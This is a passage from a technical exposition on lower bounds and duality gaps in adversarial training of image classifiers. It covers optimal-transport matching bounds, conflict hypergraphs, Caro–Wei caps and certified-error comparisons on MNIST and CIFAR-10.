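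The excess in the table's last column is called the relaxation gap. It concerns one network with fixed weights, and further computation can remove it. The duality gap of training depends on the whole network class and the data, so a better certificate does not change it. The two are easy to confuse because many certificates also come from a dual problem.

### Lower bounds from pairs of examples

Finding the best weights against a fixed attack is hard, but the best function simply predicts the most likely label at each attacked input. Its error against that attack is a lower bound on D* for every architecture.

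Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, apply this idea to two equally likely classes. If the perturbation sets of two examples with different labels overlap, the attacker can move both examples to the same point, where any classifier gets at most one of them right. If the attacker can pair off a fraction m of each class this way, every classifier has an error of at least m/2. By the minimax theorem for two classes, the largest such bound equals the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

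The computation of the bound used 2,000 training images from each class. It measured every distance between images of different classes and marked the pairs no more than twice the attack radius apart. A standard matching algorithm then found the largest set of these pairs in which no image appears twice. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also obtains universal bounds from optimal transport and computes the optimal attack by matching.

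Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bound with networks trained against PGD on classes 3 and 7 of each dataset. With Euclidean perturbations, the trained networks' error was above the bound, and training failed to converge beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because its two classes are further apart than the MNIST ones, and an attacker needs a much larger radius to make them indistinguishable. Bhagoji and colleagues also note that a stronger attack might raise the trained networks' error.

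For ℓ∞ attacks, the bound is nearly useless at the usual radii. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it is almost always zero until the radius reaches 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image uniformly grey. On CIFAR-10 it becomes positive only above 0.2, more than six times the radius of 8/255 used in the DALE experiments.

### Graphs of overlapping examples

With more than two classes, pairs no longer suffice. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, build a conflict hypergraph. Each example is a vertex, and a hyperedge joins any group of examples from different classes whose perturbation sets share a point. Let $q_v$ be the probability that a possibly randomised classifier labels example v correctly under the worst perturbation, and let $p_v$ be the example's share of the data. The lowest possible error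 is

$$1-\max_{q\ge0}\ \sum_v p_vq_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge }e.$$

Each constraint holds because a classifier's label probabilities at the shared point add up to one. The dual of this linear program gives the attacker's committed plan as a weight on each hyperedge.

In the earlier example with three classes at the corners of a triangle, each pair of perturbation sets overlaps, but no point lies in all three. The solution is q = 1/2 for each example, so the lowest error is 1/2, the dual value found there. If the radius were large enough for all three sets to meet, the three probabilities could add to at most 1, and the lowest error would be 2/3.

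The number of hyperedges can be enormous, so in practice one keeps only the small ones. Dropping constraints can only raise the maximum in the formula and therefore lower the error bound, which stays valid. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, show how much this truncation can cost. If the optimal attack brings groups of k classes together at points with a total mass of $m_k$ per class, keeping groups of at most L classes lowers the bound by at most

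$$\sum_{k>L}\Big(\frac kL-1\Big)m_k .$$

In the triangle with the larger radius, k = 3, L = 2 and m₃ = 1/3, so the loss is at most 1/6, which is exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

Either a linear program or Sinkhorn's algorithm, which smooths the problem to solve it faster, can compute the bound. Any attack that stays within the allowed radius and moves exactly the available data gives a valid lower bound, even if a better attack exists. A smoothed solution that matches the data only approximately must be corrected before it guarantees a lower bound. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (2024) starts from an exhaustive search that adds one example of a new class to each group and keeps the larger group if it fits in a ball of the allowed radius. Column generation avoids listing every group by solving the program over a changing selection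 of them.

Truncation seems to change the bound little on real images. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the bound obtained from pairs alone. At a radius of 4, the pairs took 188 seconds, the groups of three took almost three hours, and the groups of four did not finish within a day.

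Their exact bounds for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, at four Euclidean radii, also show the effect of sample size:

| Images | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 | Radius 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.0045 | 0.0260 | 0.1098 | 0.2587 |
| 1,000 training images per class | 0.0020 | 0.0193 | 0.0877 | 0.2283 |
| Test set | 0.0025 | 0.0149 | 0.0773 | 0.2181 |

The bound rises with the amount of data because more images produce more overlaps. On average, the lowest error on a random sample is no higher than the lowest error on the full distribution, because the best classifier for the sample can fit chance patterns in it. The sample bound is therefore conservative on average, although a particular sample may give a bound that is too high.

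The bound can also change abruptly under small changes to the data, because two examples exactly two radii apart conflict, but moving them any farther apart removes the conflict. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), which derives central limit theorems for these problems, constructs a sequence of three-class distributions that all have an optimal adversarial risk of 1/3, although the limiting distribution has a different risk.

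### A cap on the gap for very large networks

The same graph gives an upper bound for deterministic classifiers. A deterministic classifier can protect a set of examples only if no two of them conflict. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard, but a random ordering gives a lower bound on its size. If we put the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with, an example with c conflicts is kept with probability 1/(c + 1). Some conflict-free set is therefore at least as large as the sum of these probabilities. This is the Caro–Wei bound, and Dai and colleagues use a weighted version of it.

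A sufficiently large ReLU network can match the best deterministic classifier on a finite dataset. The perturbation sets of the protected examples are closed and bounded, and those with different labels do not overlap. A continuous function can therefore separate them with a margin, and a large network can approximate that function closely enough to label them all correctly. For such a network, P* is at most the Caro–Wei upper bound on the error, and D* is at least the bound from the linear program. The duality gap for the error count is therefore at most the difference between these two bounds, which can be computed without any training.

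On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found that these two bounds nearly coincide at the small radii common in practice. The Caro–Wei bound starts to rise sharply at a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. A large enough network therefore has almost no duality gap on these training sets at small radii. The argument does not establish how large the network must be or cover a fixed ResNet-18.

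### Bounds for the cross-entropy loss

Most networks train on cross-entropy, which is −ln v, where v is the predicted probability of the true label. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, note that the error bound still holds for this loss because −ln v is never below 1 − v. Minimising the average of −ln q instead of 1 − q, under the same linear program constraints, gives a sharper bound.

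| Three equally likely examples | Error bound | Cross-entropy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every two perturbation sets overlap, but not all three | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| All three overlap | 0.67 | 1.10 |

The resulting problem is convex but no longer linear. In a test with 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ radii. A family of losses between the error and cross-entropy is a compromise, since the bound for any of them also holds for cross-entropy.

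### A numerical sandwich

Dai and colleagues compared their lower bounds with the best certified models on a leaderboard in 2023. All the radii are Euclidean, and the datasets include all ten classes.

| Dataset | Radius | Lower bound for every classifier | Certified error of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

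Take MNIST at a radius of 2.0. The zero must be a rounded figure, because the bound for the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone is 0.0045. These digits make up about 31% of the training images, so the ten-class bound is at least 0.0014. The paper does not state which images the certified figure refers to, but the same calculation on the test set gives a lower bound of 0.0008, so the choice hardly matters. In either case the sandwich is about

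$$0.001\ \le\ D^\star\ \le\ P^\star\ \le\ 0.44 .$$

The duality gap for the error count is thus at most about 0.44 on the images used to compute the certified figure. This bound holds only for a class that contains the certified model. Some certified models use randomised smoothing, which outputs the most common of a network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Such a classifier usually lies outside the original network class.

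Write U for the certified error, R for the same model's true robust error, L for the computed lower bound, and $D^\star_{\text{all}}$ for the dual value when the classifier may be any function. The width of the sandwich splits into five parts:

$$U-L=(U-R)+(R-P^\star)+(P^\star-D^\star)+(D^\star-D^\star_{\text{all}})+(D^\star_{\text{all}}-L).$$

In order, these are the relaxation gap, the error left by training, the duality gap, the limits of the architecture against a committed attack, and the effect of truncation. On a single dataset none of them is negative, so each is at most 0.44, but we can't determine their individual sizes from the total. A strong attack on the certified model would give a tighter bound on the relaxation gap. For instance, if an attack fooled the model on 30% of the images, the relaxation gap would be at most 0.14.

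Statements about the full data distribution must allow for sampling error, which can be positive or negative. With 10,000 fresh test images, the standard error of a certified rate of 0.44 is about 0.005, far too small to explain the width.

Other results suggest that training accounts for much of the width. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships, Dai and colleagues could not get the error of a TRADES-trained WideResNet-28-10 much below 0.6 at a radius where the optimal error is near zero. Random guessing would give 0.67. They measured the error with an attack, so the true robust error may be higher. They also measured it on the training images, so poor generalisation cannot be the cause. Larger architectures helped only at a radius of 1, the smallest in that comparison.

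Removing the examples that even the optimal classifier must sometimes get wrong did not help either. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, it raised the error on the whole training set from 0.57 to 0.64. Dai and colleagues leave open whether limited expressiveness or poor optimisation causes the shortfall. For a network of fixed size, these figures are also consistent with a large duality gap.

### A problem small enough to solve exactly

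We can compute P* and D* exactly when there are finitely many networks and perturbations. For example, consider a classifier with one weight w and one bias b that predicts +1 when wx + b > 0 and −1 otherwise. The data are from the first section's example on the real line, with half of the points at 0 labelled −1, and a quarter each at −1 and 1 labelled +1. The attacker may add −1, 0 or 1 to any point.

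| Allowed w | Allowed b | P* | D* | Bound for every classifier | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| −1, 1 | −1/2, 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| −1, 0, 1 | −1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The bound for every classifier is 1/2 because the attacker can gather all the points at 0, where half have each label. In the first row, half the distance between P* and this bound is the duality gap, and the other half is due to the architecture's limits. In the second row, the whole distance is the duality gap. A random choice among the four classifiers has a worst-case error of 1/2, but the best single one has 3/4. Allowing a weight of zero closes the gap as before by adding the classifier that always predicts −1.

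The same calculation is feasible for a small two-layer network. If each of its 20 weights is −1 or 1, there are 1,048,576 possible networks. If there are 20 training examples with two whole-number coordinates, and the attacker can change each coordinate by a whole number from −2 to 2, each example has 25 perturbations and λ consists of 500 probabilities. Testing every network against every perturbation gives P*. A linear program gives D* by maximising a number t that is at most the average loss of each network under λ. The solver can start with a few networks and repeatedly add the one with the lowest average loss under the current λ, until no network has a loss below t. Each search covers every network, so it cannot stop at a local minimum, and the result is exactly D*. Repeating this for several widths would show how quickly the gap shrinks as the network grows.
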